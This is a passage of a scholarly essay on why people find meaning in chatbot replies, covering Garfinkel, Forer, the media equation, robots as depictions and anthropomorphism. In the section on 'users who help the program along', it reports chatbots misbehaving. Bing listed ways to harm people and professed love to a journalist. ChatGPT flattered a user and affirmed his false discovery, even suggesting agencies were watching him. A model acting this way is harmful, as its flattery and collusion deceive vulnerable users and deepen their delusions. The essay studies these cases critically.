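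The physics student attributed the content of his own questions to the counsellor. After asking whether he should come to school to study, he reported, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study." The counsellor told him that he could improve his habits and get the degree, and later that he could do neither. The student accepted the later answers and concluded that he should leave without a degree and join the Air Force, adding that he wanted to be an inventor and that inventors do not need degrees. He also said the main idea of the conversation was that people should learn to ask themselves questions, answer yes or no, and think out the reasons, which is a good description of what he had just been doing.

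All ten students got through the exchange without trouble. According to Garfinkel, they heard the replies as answers to their questions and felt they could tell directly what the counsellor "had in mind". When an answer was puzzling, they waited for later ones to explain it or asked another question to clarify it. When two answers conflicted, they assumed that he had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind, or did not know the problem well enough. They were surprised to learn afterwards how much of the advice they had contributed themselves.

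These findings have serious limits. Garfinkel called the exercise a demonstration and designed it to exaggerate the behaviour he wanted to examine. He had no comparison group with a counsellor who really listened, and he gives too few counts for readers to tell how many students did most of the things he lists. The students believed a person was answering, and they had to comment on every answer, which encouraged them to find meaning in it. Their questions also supplied the content, since "yes" is a relevant reply to "Should I talk to my father?" even when it is chosen at random. A student with a preference on each of ten questions can expect random answers to agree with about five of them.

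### The documentary method and trust conditions

Garfinkel explained the students' behaviour by the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person using this method treats something they see or hear as a "document", or sign, of an underlying pattern. They work out the pattern from its signs, and interpret each sign using what they think they know about the pattern. The first student took the answers as signs of an outsider's considered view of his situation. Because he assumed this view existed, he could treat a surprising answer as a sign of its limits rather than as evidence that it didn't exist.

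The method is hard for the people using it to refute. Garfinkel reports that when some of the students began to suspect a trick, they read the answers as signs of the deceit. The students found it difficult to grasp that the answers might be random.

*Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2024) connects this work with another of Garfinkel's ideas, trust conditions. People in a conversation assume that their partner is following the same rules as they are, and that the partner assumes the same about them. They also treat the partner as competent until the partner shows otherwise. They often let an unclear remark pass, expecting later remarks to settle what it meant. Users of ELIZA can do all this too. Eisenmann and colleagues argue that the program seemed human to many people because it exploited these ordinary practices, so on this view the users were not deluded.

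Garfinkel discussed ELIZA in March 1968 with the psychiatric researchers who were using it at the Boston hospital. He said the program supplies "one half" of an exchange, and that nobody can understand what it is doing until "the other violinist" plays. Weizenbaum had dispelled ELIZA's mystery by describing how it transforms any text. Garfinkel accepted the description but thought it left out what needed explaining, since the question about the boyfriend becomes a perceptive remark only when the user connects it with "Bullies".

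Eisenmann and colleagues also say that people were often more satisfied with the conversation because of the extra work they did to make sense of random answers. The 1959 report only weakly supports this. The first student called the answers helpful, but the physics student said that the last answer he received left him "somewhat unhappy", and Garfinkel did not measure satisfaction or compare random answers with real ones.

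### Breaking the exchange with LYRIC

If users normally repair a conversation without noticing, a researcher can expose the repairs by causing more trouble than users can handle. Garfinkel had often done this with people, and in 1969 he tried it on LYRIC, a program at the University of California, Los Angeles, for teaching physics and mathematics. He and his student William Korn adapted it for conversation. Garfinkel's archive contains fifteen trial runs.

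In one of them, Garfinkel typed almost nothing but hesitations. He entered "Uh" and "Well", said he was thinking about what to say, and asked for another minute. A person would probably have waited or offered help. The run ended with the message "MACHINE DOWN", which was the kind of result he wanted. In another run, Korn answered the program's questions with the words of a Beatles song until it displayed an apology and a message that it had to return control to its supervisor.

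They also wrote scripts that were likely to cause trouble for users. One responded "Your what?" when a sentence contained "my", so "I'm having problems with my mother" would get a ridiculous reply. Two others randomised the program's responses, which made them a typed version of the yes-no experiment.

On one printout, Garfinkel noted the difference between a finished transcript and a conversation someone is having for the first time. A reader of the transcript can see at once that a reply was mechanical, but the user had to respond to it without knowing what would come next. This is a good reason not to judge ELIZA's users by how foolish their conversations look on paper.

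The trials are much weaker evidence about what users do. In the runs that Eisenmann and colleagues describe, the users were Garfinkel and Korn, who knew how the program worked and were trying to defeat it. The breakdowns show that LYRIC could not continue without suitable input, but not how long someone with a real problem would have kept making sense of "Your what?" In a 1966 funding proposal, Garfinkel had suggested more informative experiments that would vary whether users believed their partner was a person or a machine. The LYRIC runs probably stopped because he did not get the money to continue.

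### How Garfinkel's account differs from Grice's

Trust conditions resemble Grice's presumption of cooperation in that people take both for granted until something goes wrong, but the two accounts differ over what meaning is. Grice holds that what a speaker means depends on the speaker's intention, which the hearer either recovers or gets wrong. In Garfinkel's account, the participants produce meaning together over successive turns, and a later turn can change what an earlier one meant.

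Grice's and Garfinkel's accounts differ on the random answers. On Grice's account, the experimenter perhaps meant "no" when he said it, as a liar means what he says. But he had no opinion about mixed marriages or study habits, so the students were mistaken when they found such opinions behind his answers. On Garfinkel's account, the conversation really did produce advice, even though the experimenter had none to give.

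Garfinkel took a similar approach to witches. In a 1964 discussion, the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that witches obviously do not exist and that sociologists should say so. Garfinkel replied that a sociologist's job is to explain how people come to treat witches as real and act accordingly. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, he approached ELIZA in the same way. They say he asked how users arrive at a meaningful conversation with the program, and did not claim that the program was intelligent.

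This is a reasonable way to study conversation, but it does not remove the error that the term "Eliza effect" describes. The student with the girlfriend did come away with the idea of talking to his father. But he also said that the counsellor was "completely aware of the situation at hand", which was false regardless of how the two of them had produced the advice. The students were "intensely chagrined", in Garfinkel's words, when they learned about the deception, so by their own standards they had been wrong about something.

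Much of what Garfinkel observed also fits Grice's theory. The students searched for what the counsellor intended, and they resolved odd answers by "imputing knowledge and intent" to him. Grice's theory can therefore describe what the students thought they were doing, and Garfinkel's account describes what they achieved by doing it. *Ethnomethodology, culture, and implicature* (Bilmes, 1993) goes further and proposes a non-Gricean account of implicature, based on ethnomethodology, Garfinkel's name for the study of how people make sense of everyday life.

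Observations that would favor one account over the other are hard to find. Both accounts can explain why students took random answers as advice. They can also explain why a later answer changed how students understood an earlier one, since someone trying to recover an intention will also revise a guess when new evidence arrives. The suspicious students do not settle the question either. They were temporarily unwilling to continue, as Grice would expect of people who have stopped presuming cooperation, yet many of them saw the sense of the answers "anyway".

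A better test would keep people's beliefs about the counsellor the same and change only the order of events. One group would ask each question after receiving the previous answer, as Garfinkel's students did, while another would write down all ten questions before receiving any answers. If meaning depends on successive turns, the second group should find much less advice in the answers, because they cannot adjust each question to fit the last reply. If it depends mainly on what people believe about the speaker, the groups should differ less. A clear result would help explain how people interpret answers, but not whether advice that nobody intended counts as meaning, which is partly a question about how to use the word.

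### Statements that fit almost everyone

People may also find a text meaningful because it is too vague to be wrong. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a demonstration of this in Forer's introductory psychology class. He gave 39 students a questionnaire about interests and ambitions, and a week later handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of which he had taken from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

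Before they learned about the trick, the students rated the questionnaire and the sketch from 0 to 5. All but one gave the questionnaire at least 4 for how well it revealed personality, and 34 of the 39 gave the sketch at least 4 for how well it described them. Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, as in Dickson and Kelly's (1985) research review, *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*.

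On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Nearly all agreed that they were critical of themselves and sometimes doubted their decisions, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. How they rated the questionnaire was not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. The student who accepted the fewest, five, still rated the questionnaire a 4.

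Most of the students were right that the statements described them, since people do tend to criticise themselves, but they wrongly took this as evidence that the questionnaire had revealed something about them in particular. Forer told the class that the demonstration showed a tendency to credit the diagnostician with too much insight, which is close to the definition of the Eliza effect. He thought people make this mistake because they recognise a trait in themselves and overlook it in others.

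Forer explained this without Grice, but the maxim of quantity may also contribute. Telling people that they sometimes doubt their decisions would be uninformative if everybody did. Readers who assume that the writer is being informative may therefore conclude that they doubt themselves more than most people do. If so, both the vagueness of the statement and the assumption of cooperation contribute to the effect. Forer's demonstration cannot show whether this happened, because every student believed that a psychologist had written the sketch for them.

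### Random sentences that sound profound

The statements in Forer's sketch were at least clear. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) tested sentences with no evident meaning, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." Two websites had produced them by putting impressive words at random into grammatical patterns.

In the first experiment, 279 undergraduates rated ten of these sentences from 1, "not at all profound", to 5, "very profound". The average was 2.6, and about a quarter of the students gave average ratings above 3. In a later experiment, 114 people rated such sentences along with some vague posts by the wellness author Deepak Chopra, and the two together averaged 2.72. Motivational quotations averaged 3.05, and plain statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" averaged 1.44. People who did better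 on a set of reasoning problems tended to give the vague sentences lower ratings, but their scores were not reliably related to how they rated the quotations.

Pennycook and colleagues suggest that some people tend to accept any statement as meaningful, while others fail to notice that a vague one calls for scepticism. They also observe that a sentence's grammatical structure implies that someone wrote it to communicate something. The same words in a jumbled order would not imply this. This seems close to the habit version of the Gricean explanation, in which a well-formed sentence is enough to make a reader look for what its author meant.

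The instructions said only that the statements came from "relevant websites" and asked people to think about what each might mean, so participants had no reason to doubt that somebody had written them. To separate the effect of vagueness from the effect of assuming an author, researchers would have to tell some participants that a computer had chosen the words at random. If the ratings stayed the same, the sound of the sentences would be enough to explain them. A sharp fall would mean that readers had been relying on the supposed author.

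Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected that the researchers had decided in advance that the sentences were worthless because a computer had generated them, although a reader might still gain some insight from one. In *It's still bullshit* (2016), Pennycook and colleagues replied that they defined bullshit by how it is produced, not by how people interpret it, and had always assumed some readers would find it profound. They also reported further evidence that more reflective people are not especially likely to find it profound.

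The two sides are largely answering different questions. A random sentence can lead a reader to a true thought about her own life without coming from a wise source, much as random answers gave Garfinkel's student the idea of talking to his father.

### How much vagueness explains

Vagueness explains much of ELIZA's success. "Please go on" suits nearly any moment in a conversation, just as Forer's statements suit nearly any person. The reply to "Bullies" comes from a template for asking whether one thing has "anything to do with" another, a question that can hardly be wrong. Users could read whatever concerned them most into such remarks.

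But ELIZA's most impressive replies were partly specific. Most of the replies in Weizenbaum's printed dialogue include words the user had typed, and the question about the boyfriend would have made no sense to anyone else. Forer's sketch included no such details. ELIZA combined the user's details with a loose connection of its own, so the replies seemed both personal and safe from contradiction. Garfinkel's students did much the same for themselves by putting all the details into their questions, which were answered only "yes" or "no".

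A specific and correct answer is different, because a source that knew nothing would probably have got it wrong. How far a true statement should raise someone's confidence that its source knows something can be written as

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(true statement | source knows) / P(true statement | source does not know)

In Forer's class, 38 of the 39 students accepted the statement that they were critical of themselves. Even if an informed source would always be right about this, the statement should multiply the odds that its source is informed by only 39/38, or about 1.03. Now suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for the exact minute of the next train, which a blind guess would get right one time in 60. If an informed source is always right, a correct answer multiplies those odds by 60. The traveller does not have to supply the answer's meaning, and she can check it at the station.

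Vagueness therefore explains much less of people's confidence in today's chatbots when they ask for train times, code or proofs. Correct answers are evidence that the chatbot has the information or can work it out, but not that it cares what happens to the person asking.

Chatbots can also produce vague text, particularly when people ask a chatbot to describe them. A user who asks for an account of her personality after months of conversation might get an accurate description based on what she has typed, or 13 statements like Forer's, and she could find either convincing. Forer advised psychologists to look for predictions that distinguish one client from another. The user could apply this advice by asking for unnamed descriptions of herself and several other people, then seeing whether she can pick out her own.

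## Social responses to computers: habit or pretence

People also greet chatbots, thank them and apologise to them. They may do this without reading anything extra into the program's text, so a theory of how people interpret text doesn't fully explain it. On one account, people learned these habits with other people and carry them over to machines, without believing that the machines have minds. On a rival account, they knowingly play along with a character that the machine presents, as an audience does at the theatre.

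### The media equation

The best-known version of the habit account is the media equation, "media = real life", proposed by the Stanford communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass (1996). They held that everyone responds socially to computers and other media, automatically and unconsciously. One of the social rules they tested concerns politeness. A reader will probably be kinder about a book if its author asks what he thought of it than if somebody else asks.

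Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation. Until recently, only living creatures, and mostly people, behaved in socially complex ways, so quick automatic responses to such behaviour served people well. Computers have not existed long enough for the brain to evolve a separate response to them. Reeves and Nass wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", which suggests that users briefly take the computer for something like a person. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon put more weight on learning. People have practised politeness and returning favours so often that they do both without thinking about who or what is in front of them. This explanation requires no belief in a mind, even a brief one, and Nass and Moon concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain their results.

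The best-known test is a 1994 experiment on politeness, which Heyselaar (2023) describes and repeats in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. CASA stands for "Computers Are Social Actors", the theory that grew out of this research. Thirty Stanford students each worked with a computer tutor. It showed them 20 facts about American culture, and they indicated how much they already knew about each. They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The program told every student that the same eight answers were right, and it displayed praise for its own teaching. The experimenters used no pictures or voices, and the program's messages referred to "this computer" instead of "I".

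Ten students then rated the tutor on the computer they had worked with, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. Those who used the same computer gave the tutor an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who used the other one. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a further sign of politeness, since honest opinions tend to differ more. The students did not have to find a hidden point in what the computer displayed, so the presumption of cooperation does not explain their ratings.

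### A failed replication

Heyselaar repeated the two computer conditions in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original script. The average score was 5.7 in both conditions, with a similar spread. Judging by the reported statistics, the difference in 1994 was about one and a half standard deviations. The new study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference a third of that size.

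Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The students of 1994 used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, and a computer that praised itself was a novelty. Heyselaar also cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated it less likable and less believable with each conversation. Other evidence fits the pattern less well. Heyselaar classes a voice-operated navigation system in 2005 as novel but a text-based chatbot in 2003 as no longer novel, although few people in 2003 can have had much experience of chatbots.

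Heyselaar points out that participants in 2022 might also have assumed that the two computers shared data, and so been polite on both. Both groups gave about the same rating as the polite group in 1994, which fits this explanation, but a comparison across three decades and two countries is weak evidence. The original result could also have been partly due to chance, because each group had only ten students.

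Each of these explanations casts doubt on the strongest claim in the media equation, Reeves and Nass's view that age and knowledge make no difference because the response comes from how the brain evolved. A learned routine, as Nass and Moon described, could fade or change with experience. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, a 2026 paper, describes a similar revision of the theory, in which people who spend a lot of time with machines may develop separate routines for them that replace the ones they learned with people.

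Evidence that people treat computers and people differently predates the replication. Shechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a typed conversation with a program that replied to everyone from the same script, but told some of them that a person in the next room was typing. Those who believed this did much more to establish a relationship with their partner, though the others may still have behaved somewhat socially towards the computer.

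Recent work has not settled whether the media equation holds for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) starts from the expectation that it does, because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. However, the study examines whose perspective people adopt, not how polite they are. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) considers whether people who insult an AI assistant will go on to insult people. If people used the same routine for both, practising it on an assistant should affect how they treat people, but the article judges the effect unclear. The evidence on robots is less favourable to the theory. In *One size fits all?*, researchers adapted a measure of considerate behaviour for robots, and participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards one another, even after the researchers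 adjusted the task.

### Robots as characters in a play

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, begin with an encounter that is hard to explain as an automatic response. A robot called Smooth offers water to three Danes, and one of them, whom they call Beth, takes a glass. When the robot says "Cheers!", she raises her glass and says "Cheers" back, although it has no arms and could not drink with her. Then she tilts her head towards her companions and talks to them in Danish, a language the robot has not used, which would be rude in front of a person. Arne walks round the robot to see what it is carrying, while Carl stands back and watches. If social cues set off the same response in everyone, all three should have replied to the robot, and Beth should not have stopped being polite to it so suddenly.

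Clark and Fischer argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction, as they do a statue or a puppet. A visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* can think about a block of marble, a statue of a man, or the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath. She can point and say "that" of any of them without confusing the marble with the warrior. Similarly, people see a robot's machinery as a figure that represents a character. Beth drinks a toast with the character, and Arne inspects the machine.

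When an audience watches *Hamlet*, one actor pretends to stab another on stage, and in the story Hamlet kills Polonius. The audience becomes absorbed in the killing and is horrified, but knows it is acted, so nobody calls an ambulance. A robot also portrays a character, but unlike a character in a play, it appears in the user's own surroundings and can act there, for example by delivering a glass of water. Clark and Fischer place virtual assistants such as Siri in the same category as robots. ELIZA fits it too, because its typed text portrays a character, "the doctor".

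This explains why people differ. In one study that Clark and Fischer describe, members of the public typed messages to a robot receptionist in a university building. About half began with a greeting, and they were also more polite, made more small talk and revealed more about themselves. The rest went straight to their questions, as if they were using an information kiosk. The setting also matters. In one experiment, 97 per cent of participants returned a robot's greeting, but in another, only 40 per cent greeted a robotic wheelchair.

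Clark and Fischer also use their account to explain some apparently contradictory answers. Ninety children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said it had feelings, and 89 per cent said a person could sell it. According to Clark and Fischer, the name "Robovie" can refer to the character, who has feelings, or to the machine, which can be sold. But people also sell dogs, which have feelings, so the participants could have been talking about a single thing that they believed had feelings and could be sold. One participant called it "half living, half not", which sounds more like uncertainty about an unfamiliar kind of thing than a description of a puppet. In *Taking a strong interactional stance*, Förster, Broz and Neerincx (2023) argue that people put robots in a category of their own.

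### Whether people know that they are pretending

Eng, Chi and Gray (2023), in *People treat social robots as real social agents*, object that knowing something is a depiction matters very little while one is face to face with it. Visitors to a haunted house would laugh if asked whether the werewolves were real, but they scream when one chases them down a dark corridor. Eng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants had to switch off a robotic cat after learning that this would erase its memories and personality. The cat pleaded with them, and people apologised to it or argued that "it has to be done!"

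In their reply, *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) agree that such emotions are real and say that their account predicts them. Students who cried at a sad film were sad about the character, though they knew that the actress had not lost anyone. Clark shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. A participant who apologises to the cat could likewise be apologising to a character.

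Other parts of the reply are less convincing. Clark and Fischer argue that if people see a robot "as" a real social agent, this implies that it only looks like one, and so depicts one. But a walker who mistakes a rope for a snake sees it as a snake, even though the rope does not depict one. Some people may make a similar mistake about robots. *Autonomous social robots are real in the mind's eye of many* (2023) defends this possibility and cites evidence that people can represent robots as independent agents, rightly or wrongly.

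Reeves (2023), in *Virtual and real*, offers a compromise. When a dinosaur appears on a cinema screen, people's hearts pound and their palms sweat before they calm themselves by remembering that it is only a movie. The fast response fits the media equation, the slower thought fits Clark and Fischer's account, and a person may switch between them. Clark and Fischer accept that quick, involuntary responses contribute to the experience, so both accounts now predict that visitors will scream at the werewolf, which makes them much harder to tell apart. The accounts still differ on someone who calmly holds a long conversation with a program. On the habit account, she isn't thinking about what the program is, while on the pretence account she knows and chooses to continue.

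Asking users whether they respond to a computer from habit or pretence may not settle the matter. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people may be unable to report accurately whether they are treating a robot as a depiction. The question could also change the answer by making people think about something they had not been considering. Clark and Fischer reply that a reader absorbed in a novel does not have to decide again at each sentence to imagine its world. Pretence therefore need not take constant effort, but this also means that a user absorbed in a pretence may look just like one acting from habit.

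### Users who help the program along

Users' efforts to keep a conversation going are better evidence of pretence than what they say about it. In *The Second Self* (1984), Turkle describes people who had learned how ELIZA worked and used this knowledge to protect the illusion. They avoided questions that would confuse the program and phrased their remarks so that its replies would seem lifelike. Others tried to trick it into talking nonsense, but she found that many more helped it. An automatic response to social cues would not explain this, because these users had to anticipate the program's weaknesses to keep up the pretence. Turkle's observations are informal, like Weizenbaum's, but they concern people who knew what the program was.

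Janet Murray, who had compared Weizenbaum to a playwright, argued in 2011 that he also wrote a part for the user. By presenting the program as a therapist, he was "scripting the interactor". People know roughly how a patient behaves: she describes a trouble, answers questions and does not ask the therapist about himself. A user who plays this part types the kind of sentence DOCTOR handles best, without knowing anything about keywords. Turkle's users helped the program deliberately, but Murray's point also applies to people who helped it without noticing.

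A large language model has no fixed role for its user, but its replies can suggest one. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, use methods from literary criticism to examine transcripts of long conversations with chatbots. They use the term "affirmative narration" for a pattern in which the chatbot draws on a familiar story, casts itself and the user as characters, and keeps agreeing with what the user contributes. Actors in improvised theatre follow the rule "yes, and", accepting a partner's idea and building on it, but they also resist each other to create tension. Roine and colleagues use "yes, and yes" to describe how the chatbots in these transcripts keep agreeing without that resistance.

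One of their cases is the conversation that the journalist Kevin Roose had with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Roose asked how it felt about its rules and what ability it would like, and its replies became more emotional. After he suggested that its makers feared it would become too powerful, it produced a list of ways to harm people. When he typed that he trusted and liked it, it replied that it loved him. Changing the subject to films did not stop this, because he was still addressing a character with tastes. The talk of love ended when he asked it to return to search mode and help him buy a rake. This fits Clark and Fischer's account well, since he left the character behind by addressing the machine as a tool.

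The case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada, fits the pretence account much less well. Over three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had developed an important mathematical theory. He called the chatbot Lawrence and thought of it as a British butler, so he was engaging with a character. But he also asked repeatedly whether the discovery was real and warned agencies about it, which a theatregoer would not do about events in a play. When he mentioned that he had not finished high school, the chatbot told him about Leonardo da Vinci and other people without formal education. When the agencies did not respond, it suggested that they were probably watching him. He gave up the belief after another company's chatbot told him that the story was false.

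Roine and colleagues explain such cases partly by the lack of a boundary. A play has a stage and a final curtain, and live role-playing games have safe words and discussions afterwards to stop the characters' feelings from spilling over into the players' lives, whereas a chatbot answers factual questions and continues fantasies in the same window. In most of their cases, the users did not think of the conversation as role-play. Their evidence is limited because they deliberately chose extreme cases, several of them from lawsuits over users' suicides in which lawyers selected the excerpts. The transcripts also cannot establish that the chatbots adopted these stories to keep users engaged, because a model trained to continue text plausibly and please its users could produce the same pattern.

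### The user who asks for privacy

Both accounts can explain why Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew what ELIZA was, would want to be alone with it. On the habit account, discussing personal troubles with something that asks a doctor's questions triggers the routine for seeing a doctor, in which patients expect other people to leave the room. On the pretence account, she is playing a patient, which is hard to keep up while someone who isn't playing watches. Clark and Fischer describe a participant who returned a robot dog's greeting and then laughed, apparently because she felt self-conscious about playing along. Neither account requires the secretary to think that the program understands her. The accounts differ from each other, and from the habit version of the Gricean explanation, in their other predictions about her.

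| | Social habit | Pretence | Habit of presuming cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stops to reflect on what the program is | Her social behaviour weakens, because it depended on not thinking about this | She can carry on, because she knew already | She may reject the intentions she found in its replies, but goes on finding them |
| She reveals something embarrassing | She feels embarrassed in front of the program, as she would with a person | She feels embarrassed if someone sees her playing, or if the character seems to judge her | No particular prediction |
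| The program prints nonsense | The routine stops if the reply no longer fits it | The character vanishes and she notices the machine, unless she chooses to cover for it | She looks for a point in the reply before she gives up |

The evidence on embarrassment counts against a strong version of the habit explanation. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people tried harder to manage the impression they gave when they believed their interviewer was human than when they believed it was a computer. *It's only a computer* (2014), on clinical interviews, proposes that people are less afraid of revealing things to a virtual interviewer, a possibility researchers have raised since people first used computers for communication. If so, a user might confide in ELIZA because it is not a person who could think less of her. The secretary's request fits this, since she asked Weizenbaum to leave. But her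 request doesn't favour pretence either, since anyone might want privacy from an employer.

Clark and Fischer compare a robot's breakdown to an actor forgetting a line or a piece of scenery falling over, which reminds the audience that they are watching a play. DOCTOR's role as a therapist made such moments rarer by excusing odd questions. *Who's there?*, another response to Clark and Fischer, argues that human roles work the same way, because people's social abilities are also limited and a role helps to account for their failures. The users Turkle watched steered the conversation to avoid breakdowns, which the pretence account explains best.

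The presumption of cooperation could be one of the social routines that Nass and Moon had in mind. People learn to be polite and to expect remarks to be relevant, and they may carry both habits over to machines without thinking. If so, Heyselaar's result raises a doubt about the Gricean explanation, because the habit of finding intentions in a program's text might also fade as people get used to programs. But that habit could outlast politeness, because a user who stops being polite to a computer still has to interpret its sentences, and she gets constant practice at interpreting sentences from people. The media equation can explain why ELIZA's user answers the question about her boyfriend civilly, but it can't explain why she takes the question to imply that he is a bully, which the Gricean account does.

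Pretence offers a solution to one of the Gricean account's main problems, which is that a user who knows ELIZA only matches keywords has no reason to presume that the program is cooperating. She can still presume that "the doctor" is cooperating, just as an audience assumes that Hamlet has some reason for what he says to Ophelia. She can then work out what the doctor is hinting at while knowing that the program is not hinting at anything. Clark and Fischer themselves draw on Grice to argue that people interpret a depiction by recognising what its maker intended it to represent, which is why viewers are not free to decide that Michelangelo's *David* is picking apples. Weizenbaum intended his users to imagine a psychiatrist, so a user who imagined one had understood him correctly.

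This solution works only while she keeps her conclusions within the pretence. If she trusts an idea about her boyfriend more because the doctor suggested it, she has made the mistake she was supposed to be able to avoid by pretending.

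## Anthropomorphism: attributing a mind to a chatbot

Some people sincerely think a chatbot has beliefs or feelings of its own, and would say so if asked. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, and have studied it in people's attitudes to animals, gods and alarm clocks as well as computers. If the Eliza effect is one example of a general tendency to see minds, Grice's presumption of cooperation may explain little of it.

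### Knowledge of humans, prediction and company

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people an animation of moving geometric shapes. All but one described a human drama in which the shapes had motives and feelings (Waytz, *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, 2013). The shapes produced no words, so the viewers cannot have been interpreting a remark. Heider thought that the motives gave the film a structure, and that viewers who saw only movements would have faced "a chaos of juxtaposed items".

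The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1757 that people have a universal tendency to conceive of all beings as like themselves. Waytz thinks Hume overstated this, because people anthropomorphize only some of the time. With Nicholas Epley and John Cacioppo, he proposed in *On seeing human* (2007) that whether people anthropomorphize a thing depends on three factors: how readily they apply their knowledge of humans to it, how much they want to understand and predict it, and how much they want company.

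People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they draw on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar, especially if it resembles a person. According to *Are you looking at me*, a Chicago Booth article on Epley's research, giving an object eyes or a voice can make people think of a human. A text chatbot has neither, but until recently almost all text that answered a reader's questions came from a person.

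The evidence about prediction comes mostly from objects and machines. Waytz describes an experiment in which an electromagnet moved marbles. Participants who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those who did not control it did so more often. In another study, the more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more of a mind they attributed to them. That is only a correlation, and people who already think their computer means to annoy them may remember more of its faults. But Waytz and his colleagues also paid a randomly selected group to predict what a robot would do, and this group rated the robot as more humanlike than an unpaid group did. In three further experiments, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably.

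Some experiments also support the idea that people anthropomorphize out of a need for company. Lonely people are more likely than others to attribute traits such as free will to an alarm clock that runs away from the sleeper. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports the same link in a larger sample of 178 people, and found that participants anthropomorphized less after being reminded of a close, supportive relationship. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) explains the link by noting that people who understand other minds find it easier to cooperate and communicate. It also cites evidence that people attribute more of a mind to those they like. A user may therefore attribute a mind to a chatbot partly because she has grown fond of it, as well as the other way round.

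The Gricean account does not predict these differences between people. On that account, a lonely user and a contented one should both expect a reply to be relevant, and paying someone to predict a robot should not affect what its movements convey. Both accounts predict that a strange reply can make a program seem more like it has a mind, but for different reasons. On the Gricean account, the user looks for the point of a remark, so a computer that freezes gives her nothing to interpret. On the three-factor theory, a frozen computer can have the same effect as a strange reply, because both are hard to predict.

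However, the theory does not explain the meaning people find in a particular text. It may explain why ELIZA's user saw a mind behind the question about her boyfriend, particularly if she was lonely or had never seen such a program. But she also had to interpret the question to think that this mind had noticed he was a bully.

### The intentional stance

For Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, wanting to predict something is a motive for attributing a mind to it. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, predicting it successfully is a justification. He called the method the intentional stance, and Waytz quotes his description of how it works:

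1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

Someone playing chess against a computer can predict that it will move its queen by assuming that it knows the rules, sees the threat to the queen and wants to win. The player could in principle make the same prediction from the computer's circuits or program, but that would take far longer. Dennett held that if attributing beliefs and desires to something reliably predicts what it does, there is no further question about whether it really has the beliefs.

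DOCTOR does badly on this test. A user who treats it as a therapist who wants to know about her troubles will rightly expect a question about her family when she mentions her mother. But if she types "You are very triangular", she will expect a therapist to be puzzled, and she will get a question about what makes her think it is very triangular. Anyone with a copy of the script and the program's rules can predict every reply word for word. Attributing beliefs to DOCTOR therefore gives worse predictions than this readily available method.

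Nobody can work out a present-day chatbot's reply by hand from the billions of values in its model. But the philosopher Henry Shevlin points out in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that he can predict what ChatGPT will print by thinking of it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with matching beliefs and goals. A user who asks for a vegetarian recipe can expect one without meat, and if she adds that she has no eggs, she can expect the reply to mention a substitute.

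Dennett was mainly concerned with when attributions are justified, but his account also suggests that sensible users would describe a program in mental terms for as long as this helps them predict it, and stop when something else works better. A Gricean interpretation need not predict anything. ELIZA's user can conclude that "the doctor" thinks her boyfriend is a bully because this makes sense of one question, whatever the program prints next. If she predicted the next reply from this conclusion, she might expect a question about how he treats her. But the program just looks for keywords in what she types, so her prediction would be right only by luck or because she had mentioned him again.

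### Fluent language as a sign of thought

Another explanation depends on language but not on conversation. People use their knowledge of the world, reasoning and goals when they write, so readers normally learn something about a person's mind from their writing. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) argues that this leads people to assume, wrongly, that anything good at language must also be good at thinking. It gives the example of ELIZA, a very basic program to which people mistakenly attributed intelligence and intentions.

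Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, for example that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", not "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language for some purpose in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and social skill. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had much formal competence without functional competence. When the researchers gave it the beginning of a sentence about the meaning of life, it produced a grammatical passage that made little sense and ended with the claim that "people are just machines".

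They also cite evidence from the brain. The areas that respond when people read or listen to sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke or similar damage, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. This is good evidence that people can think with hardly any language, but weaker evidence that something can produce fluent language with hardly any thought, which is the possibility that matters here. The best evidence for that comes from programs such as GPT-2.

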